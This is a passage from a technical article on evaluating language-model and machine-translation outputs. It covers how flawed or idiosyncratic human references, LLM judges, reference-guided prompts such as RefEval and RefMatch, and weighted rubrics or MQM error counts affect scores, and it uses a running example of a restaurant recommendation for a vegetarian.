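Asking for reasons also helps with error marks. When Kasner and colleagues reviewed models' marks alongside their explanations, they found that some of the marked "errors" were only subjective statements, such as a mention of "long-lasting usage". Without the explanation, a reviewer might have assumed the model had found a factual mistake.

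### Where a second look can mislead

People often defend what they wrote. In the VariErr data, the other annotators rejected 118 explanations for "neutral", but the annotators who wrote them stood by 92. "Neutral" may be unusually easy to defend, because one can nearly always argue that a text leaves something open. Annotators also failed to endorse 61 of their own explanations for "neutral", 35 of which their peers accepted. Self-validation and peer-validation therefore mostly flagged different explanations for this label, but overlapped much more for the other two.

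Defensiveness could be worse with free text. A person may not recognize one of their own short explanations among 1,933, but they will probably remember recommending the Indian place. They might then reject Luigi's just because it competes with their suggestion. Requiring a reason from the prompt makes this harder. Including other people's answers also helps, because a writer who rejects everything except the reference is easy to spot.

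Peers can share a mistake. The four VariErr annotators, who were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics, had similar training. In the newspaper example, two of them accepted the argument for "contradiction" even after the annotator who wrote it had given it up. One of the two had written a correct argument for "neutral" and accepted both arguments.

People also defer to judgments they are shown. Riley and colleagues added fake major-error marks at random places in one document per language pair. The translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few translators accounted for much of this. One kept 79% of the fake marks, while the median translator kept 9% in Chinese–English and 14% in English–German. Planting fake marks therefore helps identify whose endorsements to trust.

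Explanations can make a weak answer look stronger than it is. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, repeated the VariErr procedure with four open-weight language models in place of the annotators. The models wrote explanations for nearly every possible label, an average of 2.9 to 3.0 labels per item, compared with the annotators' 1.76. They then scored their own explanations from 0 to 1. The average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when a model scored each explanation separately, but the same explanations averaged only 0.50 to 0.73 when it was shown all of them for an item together.

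A judge of free text could easily make the same mistake if the evaluator shows it one answer and one well-written justification. Showing the arguments for competing answers side by side should help, though it can make a small model perform worse. When Zuo and colleagues showed each model the explanations from all four models at once, about 42 per item, the smallest Qwen model's average score fell to 0.38.

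The models were also poor at finding the annotators' errors. The best setup found 31 errors in its top 100, compared with GPT-4's 46, although GPT-4 had human explanations to read. These models date from 2024 and have 7 to 72 billion parameters, so current models may well do better.

Another result from Zuo and colleagues raises doubts about self-validation. They trained small models on the annotators' labels, with and without the self-identified errors, and compared the models' predictions with labels from 100 crowd workers. Removing the errors moved the predictions further from the crowd's labels, when it should have brought them closer. For one model, the F1 score fell from 0.58 to 0.55. The annotators may have withdrawn some valid labels, but the lower score doesn't show that they did. The crowd workers also made mistakes, which a model trained on cleaner labels would no longer reproduce.

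Finally, the facts still need checking after the writer and the other judges reconsider an answer. If Luigi's had closed last year, they might all still accept it, and someone would have to phone Luigi's to show that they were wrong.

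## When the human reference is wrong or worse

A phone call might also show that the Indian place has closed. The reference would then be wrong, even though it was right when someone wrote it. References about prices, opening hours or office-holders also go out of date, so evaluators should date them and recheck the old ones.

A reference can also be correct but worse than the candidate, or have an unusual style that rewards candidates for copying it.

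| Problem with the reference | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| It contains an error | "Take her to the Indian place", which has closed | Correct candidates lose marks, and candidates with the same error gain them |
| It is correct but weaker | "There are places to eat near the station" | A candidate that names a good restaurant loses marks for the improvement |
| Its style is unusual | "To the Indian place near the station you should take her" | Awkward candidates can outscore natural ones |

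Correcting a reference's factual errors doesn't help when the reference is worse than the model's answer. This is more likely now that models often write as well as the people they are compared with. In GDPval's re-rating, for example, new experts preferred the model's work in 23% of the cases it had lost the first time.

### References that reward imitation

The best evidence on style comes from translation. Translators tend to stay close to the original's word order and word choice, a style known as *translationese*. A machine translation in this style shares more words with the reference than a more natural translation does.

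In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tested how much this distorts scores. They used English news from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, which already had a German reference and human ratings of 22 systems. Linguists paraphrased the reference as much as they could without changing its meaning. For a headline about church bells falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle, the original reference follows the English order, while one paraphrase puts the churches' problems before the silent bells.

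BLEU scores for the best systems fell by about two thirds with the paraphrased reference, but their agreement with the human ranking (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.72 to 0.79. People had rated Facebook's system best. Among the top seven systems, it ranked sixth by BLEU with the original reference and first with the paraphrased one, though only by 0.2 points.

The matching phrases suggest why. In the output of Facebook's system, the four-token sequence that most often matched the original reference was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, with 28 matches. With the paraphrased reference, the most frequent matches carried information, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

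Freitag and colleagues also compared three of their own systems. Two used additional German text to make their output more natural, one through a second program that rewrites translations and the other through extra training data.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
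| With extra training data | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the original reference, the system that people liked least came first. The paraphrased reference gave the right order, but three systems and gaps of 0.2 points are weak evidence on their own.

Collecting a second ordinary translation didn't have the same effect. Using both translations as references gave a τ of 0.75, slightly below the 0.76 for the second alone, probably because the two had the same style. Human raters found the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the original references (81.8 versus 85.3 out of 100), even though the paraphrases were better for ranking systems. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters favour translationese because a sentence that follows the source text's structure is easier to check.

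### How human references rank against machine translations

For several years, WMT has had people mark errors in its human references as well as in the competing systems' translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the results from 2022 to 2024. Where a competition had two references, the table shows both.

| Year | Languages | Reference's rank | Segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
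| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% and 36% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% and 48% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

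A human reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. In 2024, the best system beat the best reference by only 0.13 to 0.43 points per segment, under scoring that deducts one point for most minor errors and five for a major one.

The last two columns measure different problems, and a reference can do badly on one and well on the other. The 2022 English–Chinese reference had marked errors in 86% of its segments but still ranked above every system. The 2024 English–Spanish reference had the fewest marked errors in the table but ranked eighth.

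The percentages also depend on how strictly people marked and how many people marked each segment. Each English–Chinese segment had three markers, which gave more chances to find something. Many marks concerned style, and those were almost never major, so some of them probably record preferences rather than errors. The share of segments with a real error is probably lower than the table suggests, though people also miss errors.

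### Planting errors in references

Kim and colleagues planted errors in good references to find out how automatic metrics respond to faulty ones. They took 705 English passages with German, Chinese and Korean references, which people had produced by correcting machine translations. They made seven damaged versions of each reference, each with one type of fault. GPT-5.5 wrote the reversed statements and replacement names, and a program made the other changes.

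The machine translation being scored stayed the same. Let $c_i$ be that translation, $r_i$ the clean reference, $\tilde r_i$ the damaged one, and $M$ the metric's score. The *violation rate* is

$$\nu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[M(c_i,r_i) < M(c_i,\tilde r_i)\big]$$

This rate is the share of the $N$ passages in which the translation scores higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one. The table gives the rate for five metrics, averaged over the three languages. chrF counts shared runs of characters. UniTE, XCOMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations.

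| Planted fault | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Words left untranslated | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Reference in another language | 0% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighbouring passage used instead | 0% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring passage added | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Statement reversed ("did not improve") | 6% | 5% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
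| Names swapped | 98% | 95% | 65% | 27% | 23% |

The trained metrics did better on average, but they were more tolerant of a reference in the wrong language. This may be because they use multilingual networks, which give similar representations to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. The study also included three metrics that don't use a reference, so the damage could not affect their scores.

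A metric can have a low violation rate and still score candidates unfairly when the reference is bad. Damaging the reference doesn't change the translation, so ideally the translation's score wouldn't change either. When the reference was in the wrong language, the translation's chrF score fell by an average of 40 points, yet this counts as a perfect result under the violation rate. An evaluator who had only the damaged reference would see a low score and blame the translation.

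### Swapped names

No metric handled swapped names reliably. The trained metrics missed the errors more often when Kim and colleagues swapped fewer names. XCOMET's violation rate was 9% for passages with the most swapped names and 38% for those with the fewest. Real references resemble the passages with few swaps, since 87% of the segments with a marked name error have exactly one.

Swapped names also changed which systems looked better. Kim and colleagues compared nine translation systems, which form 36 pairs, and counted how many pairs changed order when they used the damaged references. Swapped names reversed five to eight pairs for chrF and BERTScore, depending on the language, and one to three for XCOMET and MetricX. References in the wrong language reversed three or four pairs for the trained metrics. None of the other five faults reversed more than two pairs.

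However, the results for swapped names are hard to explain by the names alone. chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points, but replacing a name in the reference should normally remove matches. In the paper's German example, the altered reference also rewords the rest of the sentence. If many of the other altered references do the same, their wording may have been closer to the machine translations. A wrong name in an otherwise identical reference might affect scores much less.

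Kim and colleagues also looked at naturally occurring errors. They used one human translation from 2024 as the candidate and another as the reference, keeping only segments in which the candidate had no marked error. The candidate's average chrF score was 59.9 when the reference was also free of errors and 52.2 when it wasn't. But a metric that doesn't use the reference also gave lower scores to the segments with faulty references. Those segments were probably harder to translate, so the reference errors may explain only part of the drop.

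The seven planted faults correspond to about 38% of the errors marked in a typical reference. Kim and colleagues left out style because they wanted faults that are clear from a comparison with the source text. A reader can check a name against the source, but not whether a sentence is too stiff. *REBEAL* therefore doesn't test the problem that Freitag and colleagues found.

### References still help

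References can be useful even when they aren't the best translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of metrics and judges with human ratings. The three that agreed best with people on individual segments all used a reference: chrF, BERTScore and a similar embedding metric called YiSi-1. Their agreement scores were 0.55 to 0.56, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4.1 without a reference. But GPT-4.1 tied for first at comparing whole systems.

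The clearest test comes from the judge TASER, because its developers ran it with and without the reference. Adding the reference raised its agreement with people from 0.50 to 0.55 on segments and from 0.83 to 0.85 on systems.

The organizers found it surprising that simple metrics did so well on segments. This result may not carry over to other tests, because the texts that year were longer and deliberately difficult, and the languages were more varied.

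The quality of the reference mattered. In five language pairs, people ranked the reference above every system, and in three others it came roughly in the middle. In the second group, overlap and embedding metrics' agreement with people was lower by 0.14 to 0.16. GPT-4.1's agreement fell by only 0.03, and that of some judges that used no reference rose by as much as 0.20. The reference can't have caused those gains, so the two groups of language pairs must differ in other ways too.

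A mediocre reference can still help a grader notice a missing sentence or a wrong number. It is least useful for choosing between candidates that are both better than the reference.

### Machine-made references, or none

WMT's 2026 competition had no human references for ten language pairs. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how some were made automatically. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with various prompts, and three metrics that need no reference scored the translations. A program then chose one translation of each document.

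The first selection method chose 154 translations that a language-detection program flagged as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, since the program confuses Indonesian with Malay. For Kazakh, 54 of the 198 chosen translations were in the wrong language, nearly all in Russian. The metrics had given fluent Russian better scores than correct Kazakh. Penalizing translations in the wrong language removed all the flagged cases.

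The finished references worked about as well as human ones for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation. Agreement with the human ranking was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones. The researchers haven't tested this with other metrics, or on the ten language pairs that needed the references most.

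Machine-made references can also favor the model that wrote them. GPT-5.5 had produced 23% of the references, and it got the highest chrF score of any system, although people ranked it eighth. A model's outputs naturally resemble its earlier ones, so its score depends partly on how much of the reference set it wrote.

Grading without any reference avoids this bias, but the judge may have other biases. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes one such judge. In its scoring, machine translations that people had corrected came near the top, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may really be better, or the judge may favour text that stays close to the source. Without human ratings, its developers couldn't tell which.

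### Wrong answer keys in physics

References can be wrong even when a question has one definite answer and an expert wrote the solution. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers were right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

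*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited six existing benchmarks. For four of them, physicists examined 250 questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, and decided what had gone wrong.

| Benchmark | Faulty question or reference | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 86 | 4 | 8 |
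| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of the 250 cases. With the other two benchmarks included, the auditors attributed 194 of 308 cases to the question or reference, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model.

The 194 include ambiguous questions as well as wrong references. One question was to find the energy of a magnetic system, but it didn't specify which of two common conventions to use. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reference was correct under one convention, but a model that used the other would fail.

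The auditors looked mainly at questions that a strong model had failed, so these figures don't mean that most references are wrong. Wrong references do account for a much larger share of apparent errors when the model is strong. Suppose 5 of 100 references are wrong, and no model repeats their errors. A model that gets half of the other 95 questions wrong will average 52.5 mismatches, about 10% of them caused by wrong references. A model that gets only 2% of the 95 wrong will average 6.9 mismatches, 72% of them caused by wrong references.

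Checking only failed questions also makes the corrected scores look better. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors dropped 86 of the 202 questions. If the model had failed all 86, dropping them would by itself have raised the score to about 82%. The new score therefore depends heavily on whether the auditors were right to drop them. Checking a random sample of the questions the model passed would also reveal cases where the model and the reference made the same mistake.

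### Grading the reference as one more candidate

Evaluators can catch many of these problems by having people grade the reference in the same way as the model's answers. As in the free-text version of the VariErr procedure, the reference is one of several unlabelled answers in random order. The graders get the prompt and any source material, and they report errors separately from preferences. They learn which answer was the reference only after they have finished.

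If the graders find a real error in the reference, the evaluator should correct it and regrade every candidate, including those that matched it. If they find no error but prefer several candidates to the reference, it is still an acceptable answer, but closeness to it is no longer a good measure of quality. If they rate two candidates equally but the metric strongly favours the one that sounds like the reference, the evaluator can paraphrase the reference and see whether the difference in scores disappears.

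The reference's own grade is also a baseline, as the journalists' paragraphs were for GPT-3. A system with errors marked in 40% of its segments would do about as well as the better English–German reference from 2024, which had errors marked in 42%.

Even when the labels are hidden, graders may recognize a model's style, as GDPval's graders sometimes could, and this can make the comparison unfair. Graders also need enough expertise to judge the answers without an answer key. For a physics problem, they may have to solve it independently, which can take days.

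Kanojia and colleagues entered their machine-made references in the 2026 competition, where people graded them like any other system's translations. References from leading general-purpose models scored within two points of the strongest systems on a 100-point scale. Those from smaller models specialized in translation scored 14 to 17 points lower, although the automatic metrics had ranked them as the best available.

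## Judges, references and rubrics for answers with no single right content

Even a faultless reference is a poor basis for scoring when the prompt asks for advice, an explanation or a story. If the reference recommends an Indian restaurant and the model recommends Luigi's, answer matching rejects the model's answer because the two are not equivalent, and improving the reference would not change that. Long professional answers have a milder form of the same problem. Two doctors who reply to the same patient should agree on the diagnosis, but one may explain more or suggest trying something else first.

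An evaluator can still use a judge for such prompts, but has to ask it something other than whether two answers mean the same.

### Four designs and the restaurant

The table shows four ways to instruct a judge and how the judge would probably handle the restaurant question under each. The middle column shows whether the judge would catch an answer that ignores the context, and the last column shows whether it would avoid penalizing a different preference. These are predictions based on the instructions, not experimental results.

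| What the judge has to do | Luigi's or the steak place near the station? | Luigi's or the Indian restaurant by the station? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer, without a reference | Luigi's, if the judge notices "vegetarian" | either |
| Pick the better answer, with the reference as a guide | Luigi's | probably the Indian restaurant |
| Pick the answer closer to the reference | the steak place, unless a rule prevents it | the Indian restaurant |
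| Score each answer on criteria taken from the prompt | Luigi's | equal scores |

A judge without a reference has no reason to favour the restaurant one writer chose, but it has to recognize without help that the steak place is wrong for the vegetarian sister. A rubric can include a check that the restaurant suits a vegetarian, which makes the error hard to miss. The two designs that use the reference may penalize Luigi's just for differing from the reference.

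A judge that has to pick one of two answers also can't report that both are fine, yet people often disagree about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the cases where they disagreed, one person called a tie and another preferred one of the answers. When two people both chose an answer, they mostly chose the same one (average κ = 0.68). An evaluator who wants to separate errors from preferences should therefore allow ties or have the judge grade each answer separately.

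### What a judge can see without a reference

Judges can easily tell when an answer belongs to a different question. Krishnappa and colleagues had three judges rate the relevance of small models' answers to 1,000 r/AskReddit questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The judges saw only the question and the answer. Real answers averaged 4.1 to 4.6, depending on the judge, while answers taken from other questions averaged 1.2.

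The same judges also rated how well each answer reflected the views in the thread, this time after being shown up to 50 of the human replies. The averages for real answers were only 2.9 to 3.2. An answer can evidently address an opinion question well without reflecting the views of the people who replied. Nobody collected human ratings, so it's unclear which of the two scores is closer to what readers would think.

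Telling real answers from random ones is also much easier than ranking models. None of the automatic metrics in RECOM did both well. The largest gap between the five models in BERTScore precision fell from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09 after Krishnappa and colleagues controlled for answer length, so the metric had mostly been rewarding short answers. The judges barely separated the models either. The models may have been about equally good, which the study can't rule out because it has no independent measure of their quality.

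Judges do much worse at checking facts without a reference. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on numerical questions about solar cells. Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers when it had the reference and 45.7% when it didn't. Its estimate of how many answers were right rose from 25% to 48%, more than twice the true figure.

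Those questions have one right answer, and the reference contains it. Some parts of advice also have one right answer. A reference can help a judge catch a wrong dose or opening time, but not choose between two good restaurants.

### Where a human answer helps

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a human-written reference answer helps judges on different kinds of task. They collected four human verdicts on each of 1,752 pairs of model answers, from people who never saw the reference. The judges compared the same pairs with and without the reference. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge in the study, agreed with people.

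| Task | Without the reference | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning about numbers | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Generation, such as a poem about tacos | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Summarization | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% |

Each task had about 160 pairs on average, so a difference of three points could be chance. The gain on questions about a text is expected, because these questions have definite answers. The gain on poems and other generated text is more surprising, but a human-written poem about tacos may show the judge what length and form people expect, even though its content doesn't help in judging other poems.

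The restaurant question is most like the brainstorming and open questions, where the human answer didn't help this judge. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 1.7 points on open questions but didn't change it on brainstorming.

### RefEval and RefMatch

In earlier studies, judges often received a reference with little explanation of how to use it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, wrote two prompts with more explicit instructions.

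*RefEval* uses the reference as a guide for deciding which of two answers better follows the user's instruction, and describes the reference as effective and factually correct. The judge should check the candidates' facts against the reference, consider what makes the reference a good response, and compare how closely each candidate matches those qualities. The judge should also penalize a candidate for adding material that the reference doesn't have.

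*RefMatch* uses a judge to decide which answer is more similar to the reference. The judge first has to work out from the instruction which aspects of the reference are essential. Shared words and format don't count if the candidate fails to do what the user asked.

That last rule should stop RefMatch from choosing the steak place, but it wouldn't help Luigi's against the Indian restaurant. RefEval depends less on the reference's content, though it could still penalize Luigi's for the extra detail about vegetable lasagne.

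Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had picked the better answer. The judges were 11 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the main results, the references were written by GPT-4o rather than by people. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The table gives the judges' average accuracy; random guessing would score 50%.

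| Prompt | Reference | All five datasets | Adversarial dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older prompt | none | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt | none | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| Older prompt | GPT-4o's | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o's | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's | 79.1% | 74.9% |

RefEval gains 5.4 points over Shi and colleagues' own prompt without a reference. This is a fairer figure than the 6.8-point gain they emphasize over the older prompt without a reference, because better wording alone accounts for 1.4 of those points. The instructions mattered as much as the reference, since adding GPT-4o's answer to an older prompt raised accuracy by less than two points.

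The adversarial dataset is the most relevant to context-blind answers. In each pair, the worse answer has an attractive tone or format but departs from what the user asked. RefEval reduced the judges' mistakes on these pairs from 32% to 25%, which is good evidence that references help judges catch such answers.

The tests provide much less evidence on whether the judges penalize an answer for reflecting a different preference, because most of the pairs have a clear winner. Annotators agreed 95% of the time on the adversarial pairs, and Shi and colleagues kept only summaries on which the annotators were unanimous. They also left out brainstorming and open questions, partly because these are more subjective. A judge that always marked Luigi's down for not being the restaurant in the reference could still score well on the remaining pairs.

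References also raised agreement among the judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Some of this increase must come from more accurate judgments, but some may come from all the judges following GPT-4o's preferences.

Weak judges gained the most. RefEval raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B got slightly worse. When GPT-4o judged with its own answers as references, RefEval raised its accuracy from 86.8% to 87.6%, while RefMatch lowered it to 84.6%. Today's judges are stronger than any of these, so a model-written reference probably helps them little unless a better model wrote it.

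After a human expert corrected 23 of the references, GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval on the adversarial pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five pairs out of 319. The corrections seemed to help even GPT-4o, but the expert edited references only for pairs that it had judged wrongly, so its accuracy on those pairs could not fall.

### Weaker references and several references

References from a weaker model can still be useful. With RefEval and references from the small model Tulu-2-7B, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on four of the datasets was 73.1%, compared with 71.0% without a reference and 73.5% with references from GPT-4o. For the much stronger judge Llama 3.1 70B, Tulu's references made almost no difference (83.4%, against 83.2% without one), while GPT-4o's raised its accuracy to 85.6%.

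Shi and colleagues also tried using several references. The judge compared the two candidates against each reference separately, and the majority verdict decided the result. Three references from different models raised accuracy by 0.8 points over one, and five raised it by 0.9. Putting three references into a single prompt worked less well. The two prompts that did this reached 76.2% and 74.8% on four datasets, while RefMatch with one reference reached 77.0%.

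Voting over several references should in principle be a good way to avoid penalizing differences in taste. Suppose three people recommend an Indian restaurant, Luigi's and a Thai café to a vegetarian. Their tastes differ, but all three places are suitable. A candidate answer that recommends a fourth suitable place isn't marked down for differing from any one person's taste, while an answer that recommends the steak place does badly against all three references. This works only if the references differ. Shi and colleagues' references all came from language models, whose answers tend to be alike, and most of the pairs had clear winners, so we can't tell from their small gains how well voting over several people's advice would work.

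### References that are wrong or made by the judge

RefEval describes the reference as correct. If the reference is wrong, the harm depends on whether the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* tests this by swapping in false references and counting a verdict as accurate if it follows them. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. GPT-5 is therefore the better judge when the reference is right and its own knowledge is wrong, but it is more likely than GPT-4o to reject a correct candidate when the reference is wrong.

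Warning judges that a record is incomplete can lead them to raise more false alarms. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges looked for faults in texts with the help of a separate record, and they missed faults that fell in the record's gaps. When the instructions warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four judges went back to the texts and found most or all of the missed faults, but they also raised about as many false alarms as they had without the record. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to ignoring it, instead of checking it item by item. The test had only 24 pairs of texts with such gaps, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

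If no reference exists, the judge can first write its own answer and then grade against that. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this with 11 judges on 21 tasks. The method raised the correlation between the judges' grading and their ability to answer the question by an average of 0.35. It helps when the judge's own answer is right, but a judge with a wrong answer can mark a correct candidate down for disagreeing with it.

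When a judge writes its own reference for an advice question, it also brings its own taste into the scoring. A judge that has just recommended a Thai café may give a lower score to an answer that recommends Luigi's. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the 11 judges averaged 73.3% with their own answers as references, one percentage point higher than with the same family of prompts and no reference.

### Medical questions with several expert answers

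*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to patients' questions that several medical professionals had each answered. For two of its datasets, one on skin conditions and one on wounds, the judges saw zero to three of the professionals' replies. The table gives the average of three measures of correlation between the judges' scores and doctors' ratings in English.

| Expert answers shown | Skin: GPT-4o | Skin: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Wounds: GPT-4o | Wounds: Gemini 1.5 Pro |
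|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

One expert answer more than doubled the agreement on skin conditions. Every additional answer helped on wounds, but more answers didn't help consistently on skin conditions. Yim and colleagues suggest that this is because the replies about skin varied too much. Some came from online forums and were very short. The whole reply to one patient who had tried a spray and an ointment for months was a suggestion to consider a plantar wart.

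The table probably overstates how much references help judges recognize good medical advice. The doctors who rated the answers could also see the references, though they were free to disagree with them, so part of the higher agreement may come from the judge and the doctors relying on the same text.

Yim and colleagues also treated one expert's answer about wounds as a candidate and graded it against the other two. As the judge, GPT-4o gave these expert answers an average of 0.55 out of 1 in English and its own answers 0.61. Human experts rated their colleagues' answers higher, accepting 97.5% of them and giving GPT-4o's answers 0.86. The contrast was larger in Chinese, where the judge gave the experts' answers 0.66 and its own 0.78, while people gave GPT-4o's answers only 0.66.

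These comparisons are imperfect, since GPT-4o's answers were compared with three references and the experts' with only two. GPT-4o's answers also scored at least slightly higher on BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Self-preference can't affect those metrics, so it can't be the whole explanation. The judge's scale may also contribute, because it gives full marks only to answers that are both correct and complete, and a busy doctor's two-line reply may be correct without looking complete.

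### Turning a reference into a rubric

Instead of comparing whole answers, an evaluator can break the reference into items and check each one separately. Let $w_i$ be the points for item $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the candidate meets the item, 0 if it doesn't, and something in between if it meets it partly. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the highest possible number of points. Items with negative points describe faults, so they don't count towards it.

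An answer's score depends heavily on which items the rubric includes, as two rubrics for the restaurant question show. One, copied from the reference, gives 3 points for naming a place, 3 if it suits a vegetarian, 2 if it is Indian and 2 if it is near the station. The other, based on the prompt, gives 3 points for naming a place, 5 if it suits a vegetarian and 2 if it is open when the sister arrives.

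| Candidate | Copied from the reference | Based on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The Indian restaurant by the station would be good | 100% | 100% |
| Try Luigi's on Mill Street, which has good vegetable lasagne | 60% | 100% |
| Take her to the steak place near the station | 50% | 50% |
| Somewhere vegetarian that's open late | 30% | 70% |

The copied rubric puts Luigi's only ten points above the steak place, because two of its items describe where the writer happened to send her. The rubric based on the prompt treats the two good answers equally.

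Partial credit works well for the vague last answer, which is useful but incomplete, but it also gives half marks to the answer recommending the steak place, which the sister can't use. An evaluator can fix this by adding an item worth −5 for recommending a place that doesn't suit a vegetarian, which brings that answer's score down to 0. The evaluator can also fail any answer that misses an essential item.

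OpenAI used weighted criteria in *HealthBench* (2025), a set of 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model decides which criteria an answer meets. Dangerous advice can lower a score far more than a missing detail. OpenAI also had groups of physicians agree on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. On those, the model's decisions agreed with physicians' decisions about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

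Individual items may be easier to judge than whole answers. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) tests systems that write research overviews, and scores the overviews partly by how many key points, or *nuggets*, they cover. Its judge agreed with the majority of human experts on 83.3% of nugget labels, but on 71.4% of comparisons of two overviews' organization. The rate of agreement expected by chance differs between the two tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

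### Criteria that carry the writer's taste

High agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion doesn't show that the criterion belongs in the rubric. For example, graders can all agree that Luigi's isn't an Indian restaurant, but that doesn't show that a good answer has to recommend one. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, the experts found all the model-written nuggets relevant, but a point can be relevant without being required in every good overview.

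For each rubric item, the evaluator can ask whether a competent person could write a good answer that fails it. If so, the item records a preference, though sometimes there is a requirement behind the preference. The reference writer may have chosen a place near the station because the sister will be tired, in which case "easy to reach" is a fairer item than "near the station". Even then, the evaluator should check that the prompt supports the requirement.

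Having several references makes it easier to spot rubric items that reflect one writer's preference. If one person recommends an Indian restaurant for a vegetarian and another recommends an Italian one, "Indian" drops out of the rubric, but "suits a vegetarian" stays because it is true of every good answer. An item that all the references share may still be a common habit rather than a requirement, so someone has to check it against the prompt.

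The weights in a rubric can also reflect taste. People may agree that an answer should be both correct and kind, but disagree about whether a curt, correct answer deserves 50% or 90%. If a slight change in the weights makes two models swap ranks, their order reflects the preferences of whoever chose the weights. Reporting each rubric item separately avoids this problem but doesn't give a single overall score.

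A judge's answers to separate questions aren't fully independent. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers reported more factual errors in irrelevant texts, and a judge that rates an answer poorly overall may similarly report more specific faults in it.

### Counting errors by severity

Translation researchers often use a rubric that lists only errors. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a trained annotator compares a translation with its source, marks each error, and assigns it a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. Researchers commonly add 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a text that isn't a translation of the source at all, so lower totals are better.

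Applied to the restaurant answers, this gives:

| Candidate | Errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The Indian restaurant by the station would be good | none | 0 |
| Try Luigi's on Mill Street, which has good vegetable lasagne | none | 0 |
| Take she to Indian place near station | three minor | 3 |
| Take her to the steak place near the station | one major | 5 |
| Take the station to the Indian place near her | no usable content | 25 |

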